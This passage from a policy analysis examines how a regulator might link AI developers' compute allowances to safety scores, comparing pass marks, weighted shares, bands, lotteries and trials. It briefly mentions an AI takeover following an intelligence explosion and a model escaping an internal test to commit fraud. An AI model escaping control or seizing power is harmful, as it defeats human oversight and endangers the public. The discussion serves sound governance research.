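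Independent assessors would make political interference harder, but they also create a legal risk. In the UnitedHealthcare case, private contractors made the test calls and recommended which failures to count, and CMS repeated their reasoning almost word for word. The judge held that CMS couldn't hand over this much discretion without permission from Congress. That holding is now weaker because it relied on a Fifth Circuit ruling that the Supreme Court reversed in 2025. A compute law could avoid the argument by explicitly authorising outside assessors and requiring officials to give their own reasons.

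### How to reduce the number of lawsuits

Inviting comments on the formula and then publishing it would deal with the objection in NicQuid and make secret favours harder, but the process is slow. CMS adopted its rule on extreme results in June 2020 and first used it in October 2023. AI safety tests could be badly out of date after three years, so a law might set the formula and let the regulator replace individual tests through a faster process.

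Broad score bands would reduce the number of disputes but raise the stakes of those that remain. Suppose the regulator rounds every score down to a multiple of 10. A one-point error would then change a developer's allocation only about a tenth of the time. But if the second developer drops from 70 to 69, its score counts as 60 and it loses 3 units instead of 0.3. If each point were worth less than the cost of a lawsuit, bands could create disputes that would not otherwise have been worth pursuing. For compute, where a single point could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, bands would probably prevent many more disputes than they caused.

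Appeals also need deadlines. UnitedHealthcare got its decision 53 days after suing, but Humana's dispute lasted about a year, which is as long as a disputed compute share might apply. The law could make developers appeal to the regulator first, within perhaps 30 days, and require the regulator to answer quickly. In one of its internal appeals, CMS doesn't let insurers challenge the scoring method or the cut-offs, but SCAN still challenged the cut-offs in court.

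Congress could also restrict who may sue. The tobacco law lets anyone adversely affected challenge a refusal of approval, but only the holder of an approval can challenge its withdrawal. A compute law could similarly let developers contest only their own scores. Rivals could then report suspected cheating to the regulator but couldn't sue over it.

The regulator could also hold some compute in reserve so that a successful appeal doesn't reduce any other developer's allocation. Under weighting, a small reserve may be enough. If the regulator keeps 5 units and divides the other 95, the third developer gets 22.8. If an appeal then raises its score from 60 to 70, it is entitled to 25.6, and the extra 2.8 units can come from the reserve.

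A pass mark needs a much larger reserve. Suppose a regulator with 100 units holds back 20 and divides the other 80 equally among the three developers that pass, so each gets 26.7. If a fourth developer later proves that it should have passed too, it should have received a quarter of the 80, which is 20 units. Providing those units without taking compute from the others uses the whole reserve.

After the appeals deadline, the regulator could release any of the reserve it hadn't needed. If a 20-unit reserve sat idle for 60 days, developers would lose the equivalent of about 3.3 units for a full year, compared with 0.8 for a 5-unit reserve. Any compute that a developer lost because of a rival's complaint should stay unused until the next year. If the regulator gave it to the other developers, they would again benefit from attacking each other's scores.

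## Does it make sense to reward safety with more compute?

Rewarding safety with compute can reduce risk, but a regulator can give too much, because compute is also the source of the risk. An AI developer that earns more compute can train more capable models and run more copies of them, whereas a hospital doesn't become more dangerous when it earns a bonus for good care.

The cap limits this problem but doesn't remove it. A weighted share moves compute to developers with higher safety scores without raising the total. Whether that lowers the overall risk depends on how quickly a developer's risk grows with its compute.

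### How far to tilt the division

Suppose two developers share an allowance of 100 units of compute, and risk is proportional to compute. Each unit adds 1 point of risk at the safer developer and 3 at the other. An equal split gives 50 + 150 = 200 points, and giving the safer developer 75 units reduces the total to 75 + 75 = 150. Each further unit moved to the safer developer removes another 2 points, so the regulator should give that developer the whole allowance.

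The answer changes if risk grows with the square of each developer's compute, so that a developer with twice as much is four times as dangerous:

| Safer developer / other developer | Risk proportional to compute | Risk growing with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 75 / 25 | 150 | 7,500 |
| 90 / 10 | 120 | 8,400 |
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 10,000 |

If risk grows with the square of compute, the best split gives the safer developer 75% of the allowance and the other developer 25%. Raising the safer developer's share further would add more risk than cutting the other's share would remove.

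More generally, let risk grow with compute raised to a power *k* greater than 1. Total risk is lowest when the safer developer has

3 raised to the power 1 ÷ (*k* − 1)

times as much compute as the other. If *k* is 1.5, the best division is 90/10, and if *k* is 3, it is about 63/37. A regulator could produce any of these with a weighted share by making the score 1 divided by the risk per unit and choosing how steeply to weight it. Plain weights give 75/25, squared scores give 90/10, and square roots give 63/37.

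Nobody knows the value of *k*. It could be well above 1 if a very large developer can build models with dangerous abilities that smaller developers can't reach, or below 1 if extra compute brings diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* adds that some uses of compute contribute more to a model's capabilities than others, so two developers with equal compute may differ in risk.

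Possible mistakes in the scores are a reason to divide compute more evenly. If the regulator gives 75 units to the riskier developer by accident, proportional risk rises from 200 to 250. That increase equals the reduction from ranking the two correctly, so the uneven split is worthwhile if the regulator is right more than half the time. With squared risk, the same mistake raises the total from 10,000 to 17,500, and the regulator has to be right more than 75 percent of the time. A 60/40 split would lower that threshold to 60 percent.

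The reward can also make a correct score out of date. A developer earns its score with the models it has now, then uses the extra compute to build more capable ones. In the proportional case, if those models raise the safer developer's risk per unit from 1 to 1.67, a 75/25 split is no better than an equal one.

A pass mark also concentrates compute when it excludes someone. If the riskier developer fails and the safer one receives all 100 units, proportional risk falls to 100, but squared risk stays at 10,000, the same as under an equal division. The regulator could instead retire the 50 forfeited units, so that nobody may use them that year. That would cut proportional risk to 50 and squared risk to 2,500, but it would leave half the allowance idle, and customers would lose the services it could have provided.

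### When a lead feeds itself

A developer that gets more compute this year may find it easier to score well next year. It can run more safety tests and experiments, and it can hire more safety staff with the money it earns from customers.

AI agents strengthen this effect because they turn compute directly into labour. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel, and that this advantage grows as AI improves. Parrack is writing about the United States, which has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but the same should be true between companies. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems have begun to do more of the work of building their successors.

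Suppose two equally careful developers score 60 and 50, and the difference is pure luck. Their later scores depend only on their compute. The leader's percentage of the allowance then develops like this:

| Year | Plain weights, score grows with the square root of compute | Plain weights, score proportional to compute | Squared weights, score proportional to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 59.0 |
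| 2 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 67.5 |
| 3 | 51.1 | 54.5 | 81.1 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 94.9 |

A developer's lead grows if the exponent in the weighting rule times the exponent linking scores to compute is above 1, and fades if the product is below 1. With a weighting exponent of 4/3, which would match the best pass mark for four equal developers, a lucky lead would grow if scores rose faster than compute to the power of 3/4. Steeper weights therefore get more effort out of developers but also make it more likely that one of them ends up with most of the compute.

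A pass mark prevents this among the developers that pass, if the compute is divided equally between them. But a developer that fails loses the compute it needs for the research and testing that would help it pass next time. The regulator could leave it a small ration for that purpose. Small developers would be at a disadvantage under either design, because much of the cost of preparing for an assessment is the same whatever a developer's size.

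### Restricting what the extra compute is for

How a developer uses extra compute probably matters more than how much it gets. Gan's model of how a lab should divide its compute roughly illustrates this. Gan assumes that half of the lab's safety progress comes from work that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the fraction of compute used for safety research.

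A lab with 100 units of compute might use 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. If it receives another 10 and divides them in the same proportions, capability research speeds up by about 5 percent and safety research doesn't speed up at all. If it uses all 10 for safety, safety research speeds up by about 33 percent and capability research stays the same. These estimates assume that the speed of safety research depends only on the fraction of the lab's compute it gets, which may be wrong. But if the speed depended on the amount instead, dividing the 10 units in the usual proportions would speed up safety research by only about 2 percent, so restricting the reward to safety research would still be much better.

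Restricting only the extra units isn't enough, because the lab can move compute between uses. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". If the lab receives 10 units reserved for customers, it can serve customers with those and move 10 of its original 45 to capability research. A regulator would therefore have to limit the lab's total compute for capability research, in this case to 50 units. Unlike under the AI Futures Project's uniform compute floors, a safer developer would still get more compute than a less safe one.

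Restrictions on use could also slow AI progress considerably. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would make such a shift conditional. A government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move resources from that research to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. This would avoid slowing research that isn't yet dangerous, but someone would have to notice in time that a company had crossed a threshold.

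Serving customers also carries risks, because customers can misuse models and developers can train new models on the results. In Larsen and Dean's example, 2 percent of a company's compute serves customers but also contributes to training. They count it towards capability research, raising that total from 64 to 66 percent.

### What counts as capability research

Any restriction of this kind depends on a definition of capability research, and nobody has a precise one. Larsen and Dean count all compute used for work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This covers training more capable models, running experiments on algorithms, preparing data and using AI internally for any of these. They admit that many cases are borderline.

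Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition:

- Limiting the activities it covers must substantially slow AI progress.
- This must remain true when companies change or relabel their work to avoid the limit.
- Reasonable experts must largely agree on how to classify a given activity.

Counting everything a company does would meet all three but leave no room for safety research or serving customers. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some activities, including narrow kinds of safety work and product development, and would drop those two exemptions if they proved too hard to judge. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they care little about how the definition treats activities that use very little compute.

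That preference makes sense for a limit but causes problems for a reward. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful. Under a broad definition, a developer couldn't use its reserved compute for this work, even though the work might be some of the most valuable safety research. A narrow definition would allow it, but would also allow capability research that the developer had described as safety research.

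Companies don't yet keep the records needed to settle such cases. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labels for a single week, that safety used about 6 percent of its research compute.

### Where the compute for safety should come from

A developer can do more safety research without extra compute by diverting compute from its customers or from its own capability research. Gan asks which option harms customers less for the same reduction in risk.

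The model has one lab, which starts with the 50/5/45 division above and doubles its compute every six months. As in the AI Futures Project's example, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator tries to reduce that chance under two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received in those 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

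| Policy | Safety research, percent of compute | Chance of catastrophe, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 | 75 |
| Customers give up a constant portion | 14.8 | 57.7 |
| Customers give up more at the start | Over a third at first, falling to 5 | 51.0 |

Safety research is most useful early because whatever the lab learns reduces the risk for the rest of the period. Customers also lose less then, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well improves the best result by less than 1 percentage point. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to about 14 percent.

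Whether capability research should also give up compute for safety depends mainly on what happens after the 18 months, when the lab no longer needs that research. If customers can then use the compute this frees, delaying the research hurts them a lot, so taking the safety compute from their share during the 18 months hurts them less. If they can't, slowing the research hurts them little. The answer changes at the point where customers would end up with 63.5 percent of the lab's compute.

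That answer depends on how the lab's compute is initially divided. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of it, the lab loses less by cutting research, regardless of how much compute customers can use later. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes from these figures that safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

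Gan also tests what happens when a regulator must fix the division before knowing how safety research works. The most harmful uncertainty is whether safety research also advances capabilities. In the main case, where customers can use all the freed compute, the chosen rule could leave the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a better-informed choice would. Knowing the answer would remove the whole gap, which is a good reason to study borderline research projects before writing them into law.

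These results follow from assumed risks, and the model leaves out competition between labs. It also assumes that a regulator can see and enforce how the lab uses its compute. It therefore can't show whether a weighted share is better than a pass mark. It suggests that safety research needn't depend on a compute bonus, because a lab can greatly increase that research using compute it already has. But a lab competing for customers and better models may not choose to do this, which is the argument for the bonus.

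### Other rewards

A government could reward safety with money instead. Under a binding cap without resale, a developer couldn't use a cash prize to buy more compute, so the prize wouldn't shift any risk towards the winner. But cash might be a weaker incentive than compute. Gan infers from Anthropic's statements about unmet demand that the company values research compute more than the revenue it could earn by serving customers with the same chips.

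Another possibility is protection from lawsuits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies to set safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. Victims couldn't sue a certified developer for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models.

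The protection wouldn't cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as fraud committed by a model that escaped from an internal test. A private body could withdraw a developer's certificate for breaking the standards. If the commission found that the body had been negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would lose protection. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a body known for being lenient.

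Ball's certificate is pass-fail, but a government could vary the reward by score. Ball suggests full protection might apply only to harm below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, courts could presume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. A regulator could raise the limit for developers with better scores.

One developer's certificate takes nothing from another, as a share of a capped allowance would, so rivals have less reason to attack it. Ball considers it senseless to limit compute within the domestic economy and would therefore reject the cap itself. Ball also warns that using chips to monitor what people run on them would create a security weakness in every machine and could push AI use underground.

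Liability protection has a drawback similar to that of extra compute, because it rewards a safe developer by making later carelessness less expensive. A developer that no longer pays when customers misuse its models has less reason to prevent misuse beyond what the certificate requires. Amodei and Mowshowitz both oppose letting compliance shield companies from liability. Promising a company that victims can't sue over a catastrophe that kills millions of people also gives it little extra reason to be safe, because no company could pay for the damage anyway.

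## Can a pass mark and a weighted share be combined?

Yes, and some combinations avoid the worst faults of both designs. A minimum score keeps the least careful developers away from compute, and a graded reward above it gives the rest a reason to keep improving. But whether the graded reward has any effect depends on small details, and in the most obvious version it has no effect.

### A pass mark with a scored slice

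A regulator could exclude developers below a pass mark, divide most of the allowance equally among the rest, and divide a small part according to score. The earlier model has four equal developers, an allowance worth 100 and a cost of 1 per point. Here, the pass mark is 10 and 20 percent of the allowance is divided according to score.

If the slice rewards the whole score, no developer goes beyond the 10 points needed to pass. A developer that moves from 10 points to 11 while the others stay at 10 raises its portion of the slice from 25 to 26.8 percent. That increase is worth less than 0.4, but the extra point costs 1. A slice of 20 on its own would lead each developer to earn only 3.75 points, a fifth of the 18.75 it would earn under a full weighted share, and all four have already earned more than 3.75 to pass.

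The regulator can fix this by counting only the points above the mark. All four developers then start from zero in the competition for the slice, and each adds 3.75 points, reaching 13.75.

| Size of the slice | Points each if the whole score counts | Points each if only points above 10 count |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 13.75 |
| 50% | 10 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 15 | 25 |

When the whole score counts, the slice has to exceed 53 percent of the allowance before anyone does more than pass.

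According to *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025), contestants make no effort if every prize is equal, and a prize for last place lowers everyone's effort. Among developers that have already passed, the equal portions work like a prize for last place. The regulator still shouldn't move all of the equal portions into the slice, because each developer would then have to spend 28.75 on compute worth 25, and some would drop out.

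Counting from the mark makes each point matter more, including the points that evaluators get wrong. In the running example, with scores of 80, 70, 60 and 40 and a pass mark of 50, a 20 percent slice gives these shares:

| Developer | Score | Share if the whole score counts | Share if only points above 50 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 34.3 | 36.7 |
| Second | 70 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Third | 60 | 32.4 | 30 |
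| Fourth | 40 | 0 | 0 |

One more point brings the third developer 0.07 units if the whole score counts and 0.27 if only the points above 50 do, compared with 0.30 under a full weighted share. At the $1 billion per unit assumed earlier, 0.27 units would be worth about $270 million, even though four fifths of the allowance doesn't depend on the exact score. So a slice large enough to motivate developers is also large enough for them to sue over. The slice does limit the damage from a bad score above the pass mark, since the third developer has only 3.3 units of it to lose, but it doesn't help a developer that wrongly fails.

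The slice handles paperwork better than a low pass mark does. If presentation can again earn each developer at most 10 points, all four still pass a mark of 10 on presentation alone, but they have to reduce risk to earn the next 3.75 points.

The auction designed by Bornstein and colleagues also combines the two approaches, adding a premium to a minimum standard. The EU's carbon market instead starts with a graded allocation and attaches pass-fail conditions to 20 percent of it.

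### Broad bands

A regulator could instead sort scores into a few bands and give every developer in a band the same share. For example, a developer might get nothing for a score below 50, four parts of the allowance for 50 to 64, five for 65 to 79, and six for 80 or more. The four developers would then get 40, 33.3, 26.7 and 0 units.

As with rounded scores, developers have no reason to dispute a point that leaves them in the same band, but they have more compute at stake when a point would move them to another. If the second developer had 65 points and lost one, its share would drop from 33.3 units to 28.6, about 16 times the loss under plain weighting.

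Bands have to be wide compared with the errors in the scores. If these errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, a developer whose true score is in the middle of a 10-point band is put in the wrong band 32 percent of the time. This falls to 13 percent for a 15-point band and 0.3 percent for a 30-point band. A developer whose true score is right at an edge is put in the wrong band about half the time, however wide the bands are.

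Developers will tend to end up near the edges, where effort brings the most reward. Economists call such an edge a notch, meaning a point where a small change in behaviour produces a jump in a tax or subsidy. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) studied the American Gas Guzzler Tax and the fuel economy labels that cars must carry, and found that carmakers manipulated their ratings to just qualify for better treatment. By analogy, a developer with 62 points would look for the fastest way to gain three more, which might well be better documents, and one with 66 would stop trying to gain points. A researcher can spot a suspicious cluster just above a line among thousands of cars, but a regulator can't do the same with four developers.

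A regulator can soften the notch at a pass mark by replacing it with a slope. *Contest Design with Threshold Objectives* (2021) considers contest designers who care about progress between a lower and an upper threshold, instead of a single threshold. Suppose a developer's weight rises steadily from zero at 45 points to full weight at 55. A third developer would then get 16.7 units with 49 points and 20 with 50. That extra point would add 3.3 units, compared with 33.3 under a bare pass mark. The regulator would need precise scores only between 45 and 55, but developers in that range would have a reason to dispute every point.

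### When coarse grades get more effort

Incentives, as well as measurement error, can be a reason to use coarse grades. *Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) concludes that students who care mainly about their rank often work harder when they are graded A, B or C than when they are given exact marks.

A strong student might score 90 with work and 80 without, while a weaker one scores 75 at best. If exact marks decide the ranking, the strong student comes first even without working. If an A starts at 85 and a B covers 70 to 84, an 80 only ties with the 75, so the strong student has to work to stay ahead.

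This argument is weaker for compute. Under a weighted share, a score of 90 earns more compute than a score of 80 whatever competitors do, so a leading developer still gains from extra points. Coarse grades would be better mainly if one developer were far ahead and cared more about beating its rivals than about how much compute it got.

Goel finds that increasing a middle prize makes weaker contestants try harder and the strongest try less, because the strongest can settle for it. A regulator that worries most about the most capable developers should therefore give the middle band less compute.

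For compute, the better reason to use bands is measurement error. If evaluators can't reliably tell a score of 67 from a 72, giving the 72 a larger share mostly rewards luck. If they can, bands discard useful information and remove most of the incentive to improve within a band.

### Several rising pass marks

A regulator could also set a series of pass marks, each of which unlocks more compute. In the model, suppose a score of 10 earns one part of the allowance and a score of 20 earns two. If all four developers score 10, each gets compute worth 25. A developer that raises its score to 20 then gets two parts out of five, worth 40, for an extra cost of 10. The others follow, because the last developer still at 10 would get compute worth only 14.3. All four end up at 20, again with compute worth 25 each.

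The lower mark protects developers if the regulator has misjudged what safety work costs:

| Rule | Points each if a point costs 0.5 | If it costs 1 | If it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 20 | 20 | 20 | Two developers reach 20, two drop out |
| Pass marks of 10 and 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Pass mark of 10, 20% slice for points above it | 17.5 | 13.75 | 11.9 |
| Weighted share | 37.5 | 18.75 | 9.4 |

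When each safety point takes 2 units of resources, moving from the lower pass mark of 10 to the higher one of 20 takes 20 units and gains at most 15, so everyone stays at 10 and nobody loses all their compute. When safety work takes few resources, two pass marks still lead to much less of it than weighting shares by safety does.

Rising pass marks are easier to measure than bands of a single score because they don't have to share a scale, so nobody has to decide how many points of security equal a point of monitoring. The lower mark could require protection against model theft, and the higher mark could require a monitoring system that evaluators have seen catch a staged violation.

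*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for sorting AI systems into tiers, warns that the usefulness of tiers depends on how workable their boundaries are. It assesses each system on four criteria and assigns the highest tier that any of them indicates. For capability, it uses training compute as an easily checked first indicator, but says the choice between its second and third tiers should depend mainly on tests for dangerous abilities. A compute regulator could divide its evaluators' time similarly, using quick checks at the lower pass mark and time-consuming tests only for developers that want more compute.

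The equivalent rule for compute would give each developer only as much as its weakest area allows. A developer that scores 30 for security and 90 for documents averages 60 and passes a mark of 50. Under the stricter rule, its high score for documents can't make up for its low score for security.

Rising marks can also make rivals less hostile if each mark unlocks a fixed amount of compute. Suppose the lower mark gives every developer that meets it 20 units and the higher one gives 5 more. If a developer misses the higher mark, its 5 units stay idle, so nobody gains from its failure. If it wins an appeal, the regulator can release those units without taking compute from anyone else. However, this weakens the incentive to do more work. Developers that need at least 1 unit of compute to justify each point of work will do at most 5 more points for the extra 5 units, half of what they did when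 scoring higher also took compute from their rivals.

### A lottery or an auction among those who pass

A regulator could also use a lottery to choose which of the developers that pass get compute. Some research funders already use lotteries. The British Academy draws lots among certain grant proposals that meet its quality threshold, and the Swiss National Science Foundation may do so among proposals at its funding line.

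*Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) shows that a lottery among those who reach a threshold can produce the most total effort. The threshold should be set where the cost of reaching it equals the value of a prize times the chance of winning one. For one prize worth 100 among four developers, that is 25 points, the same as the highest mark all four could meet under equal division. A lottery therefore gets no more effort than equal division if developers can use any amount of compute, but it becomes useful when small amounts are worth little. If a worthwhile training run needed 50 units, the regulator could draw two winners out of four, and each developer would have an even chance of winning compute worth 50.

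Valvassori Bolgè finds that lotteries work better as incentives when the designer can measure performance more precisely. Funders usually justify lotteries on the opposite ground, that they can't rank similar proposals. When scores are noisy, extra effort barely changes the chance of passing, so the designer needs the full value of the prize to motivate anyone and should give prizes to the top scorers. If contestants have different costs, the best rule may need several steps. The model assumes very many contestants, so it is only a rough guide to an industry with a handful.

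A lottery among developers that pass would leave them nothing to dispute except the draw. But they would find it very hard to plan, and they could still pass with good paperwork.

An auction gives compute to the highest bidders, but it can remove developers' reason to meet the pass mark. If four equal developers value each unit at 1, they will bid the price up to 1 and make no profit from the compute. None of them would then spend 10 on safety just to be allowed to bid. If competition were weaker and they kept half the value, at least one would drop out if the pass mark were above 12.5.

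Christoph's proposed risk multiplier would partly restore the incentive, because safer developers would need fewer permits. Christoph would also use auction revenue to pay for audits and evaluation, particularly in countries that lack them. Officials have less to decide in an auction, so there is less to litigate, but adding multipliers brings back disputes over scores.

### Starting with a pass mark

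A government could begin with a pass mark and add scores later. The AI Futures Project similarly recommends starting with the simplest of its proposals to slow AI and working towards those that are harder to run but better if a government runs them well.

The order should be decided by what a regulator can observe. Gan points out that enforcing minimum fractions of compute requires knowing how companies classify their compute, and that banning recent models from AI research requires knowing which models the researchers use. Enforcing a ceiling on risk requires knowing the risk, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces it. In a separate paper, Gan lists what researchers would need to measure: research compute, customer use and idle capacity, capability progress, and how quickly particular safety work lowers the assessed risk. Auditors can count most of these, but not the last,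 which matters most for a safety score.

Better evidence would also lower the cost of regulation. In Gan's scenario, one policy whose guarantees hold even if safety research turns out much less productive than expected costs customers 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If the research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a lighter policy costs them 4.1 percent.

A regulator could gather evidence by scoring developers for a year or two without letting the scores affect their compute allowances. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests testing the systems for verifying how companies use compute before enforcing anything, although it would prefer to pilot the actual rules.

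If taking part in the trial were voluntary, the regulator should probably publish only coarse results. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, explain why certifiers often test products precisely but report only a pass. Suppose developers' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a developer joins only if taking part raises its reputation by at least 40 points. If the regulator publishes exact scores, only developers above 80 join. If it publishes only whether they scored above 50, the top half join, because a developer with 55 gets the same reputation as one with 95. This roughly halves the public's average squared error in judging developers. Publishing only a pass for scores between 40 and 80, and exact scores above 80, halves the error again.

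This reason for using coarse grades no longer applies when participation is compulsory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels gave exact or finely graded results, while all 5 compulsory labels did.

### What would justify attaching compute to scores

The trial should show that different evaluators reach similar scores. If two teams assess the same developer independently, their disagreements show how much scores vary by chance. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, two developers whose true scores are 5 points apart come out in the wrong order 24 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that falls to 4 percent.

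Scores should also predict results that aren't used to calculate them, such as those of later surprise inspections. This is hard to establish with so few companies. Meaningless scores would put four developers in the same order as their inspection results one time in 24, so a single match would prove little. The regulator would need to repeat the comparison several times, preferably with different models.

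The regulator should also find out how easily developers could game the score. It could hire a team to raise a developer's score using only better documents and test coaching. If the team gains 10 points, a pass mark of 10 is worthless, and the regulator has to set a higher one or change the score. Basing the mark on developers' own trial results would bring back the ratchet effect.

Even a successful trial will give overly optimistic results, because developers have little reason to game a score that earns them nothing. The first slice of compute allocated by score should therefore be small. The AI Futures Project similarly set its starting minimum for safety research at 5 percent so that little would be lost even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability research. A 5 percent scored slice could misdirect at most 5 of the 100 units. In the model, it would add less than one point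 of safety work per developer, so it would mainly be useful for showing how developers behave when scores affect their compute.

To check whether developers are improving safety or only their scores, the regulator could reward half the indicators and keep measuring the others without reward. If the rewarded half rose by 12 points and the rest by 2, developers would probably be chasing the score, or at least neglecting the unrewarded indicators. If both halves rose and surprise inspection results improved too, there would be a good case for increasing the weighted share.

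There may not be time for all of this. In August 2026, members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. They are confident that aggressive slowing would be worthwhile by that point, and two years of trials could end after it. The initial pass mark therefore has to be strict enough to be useful even if the regulator never adds scores.
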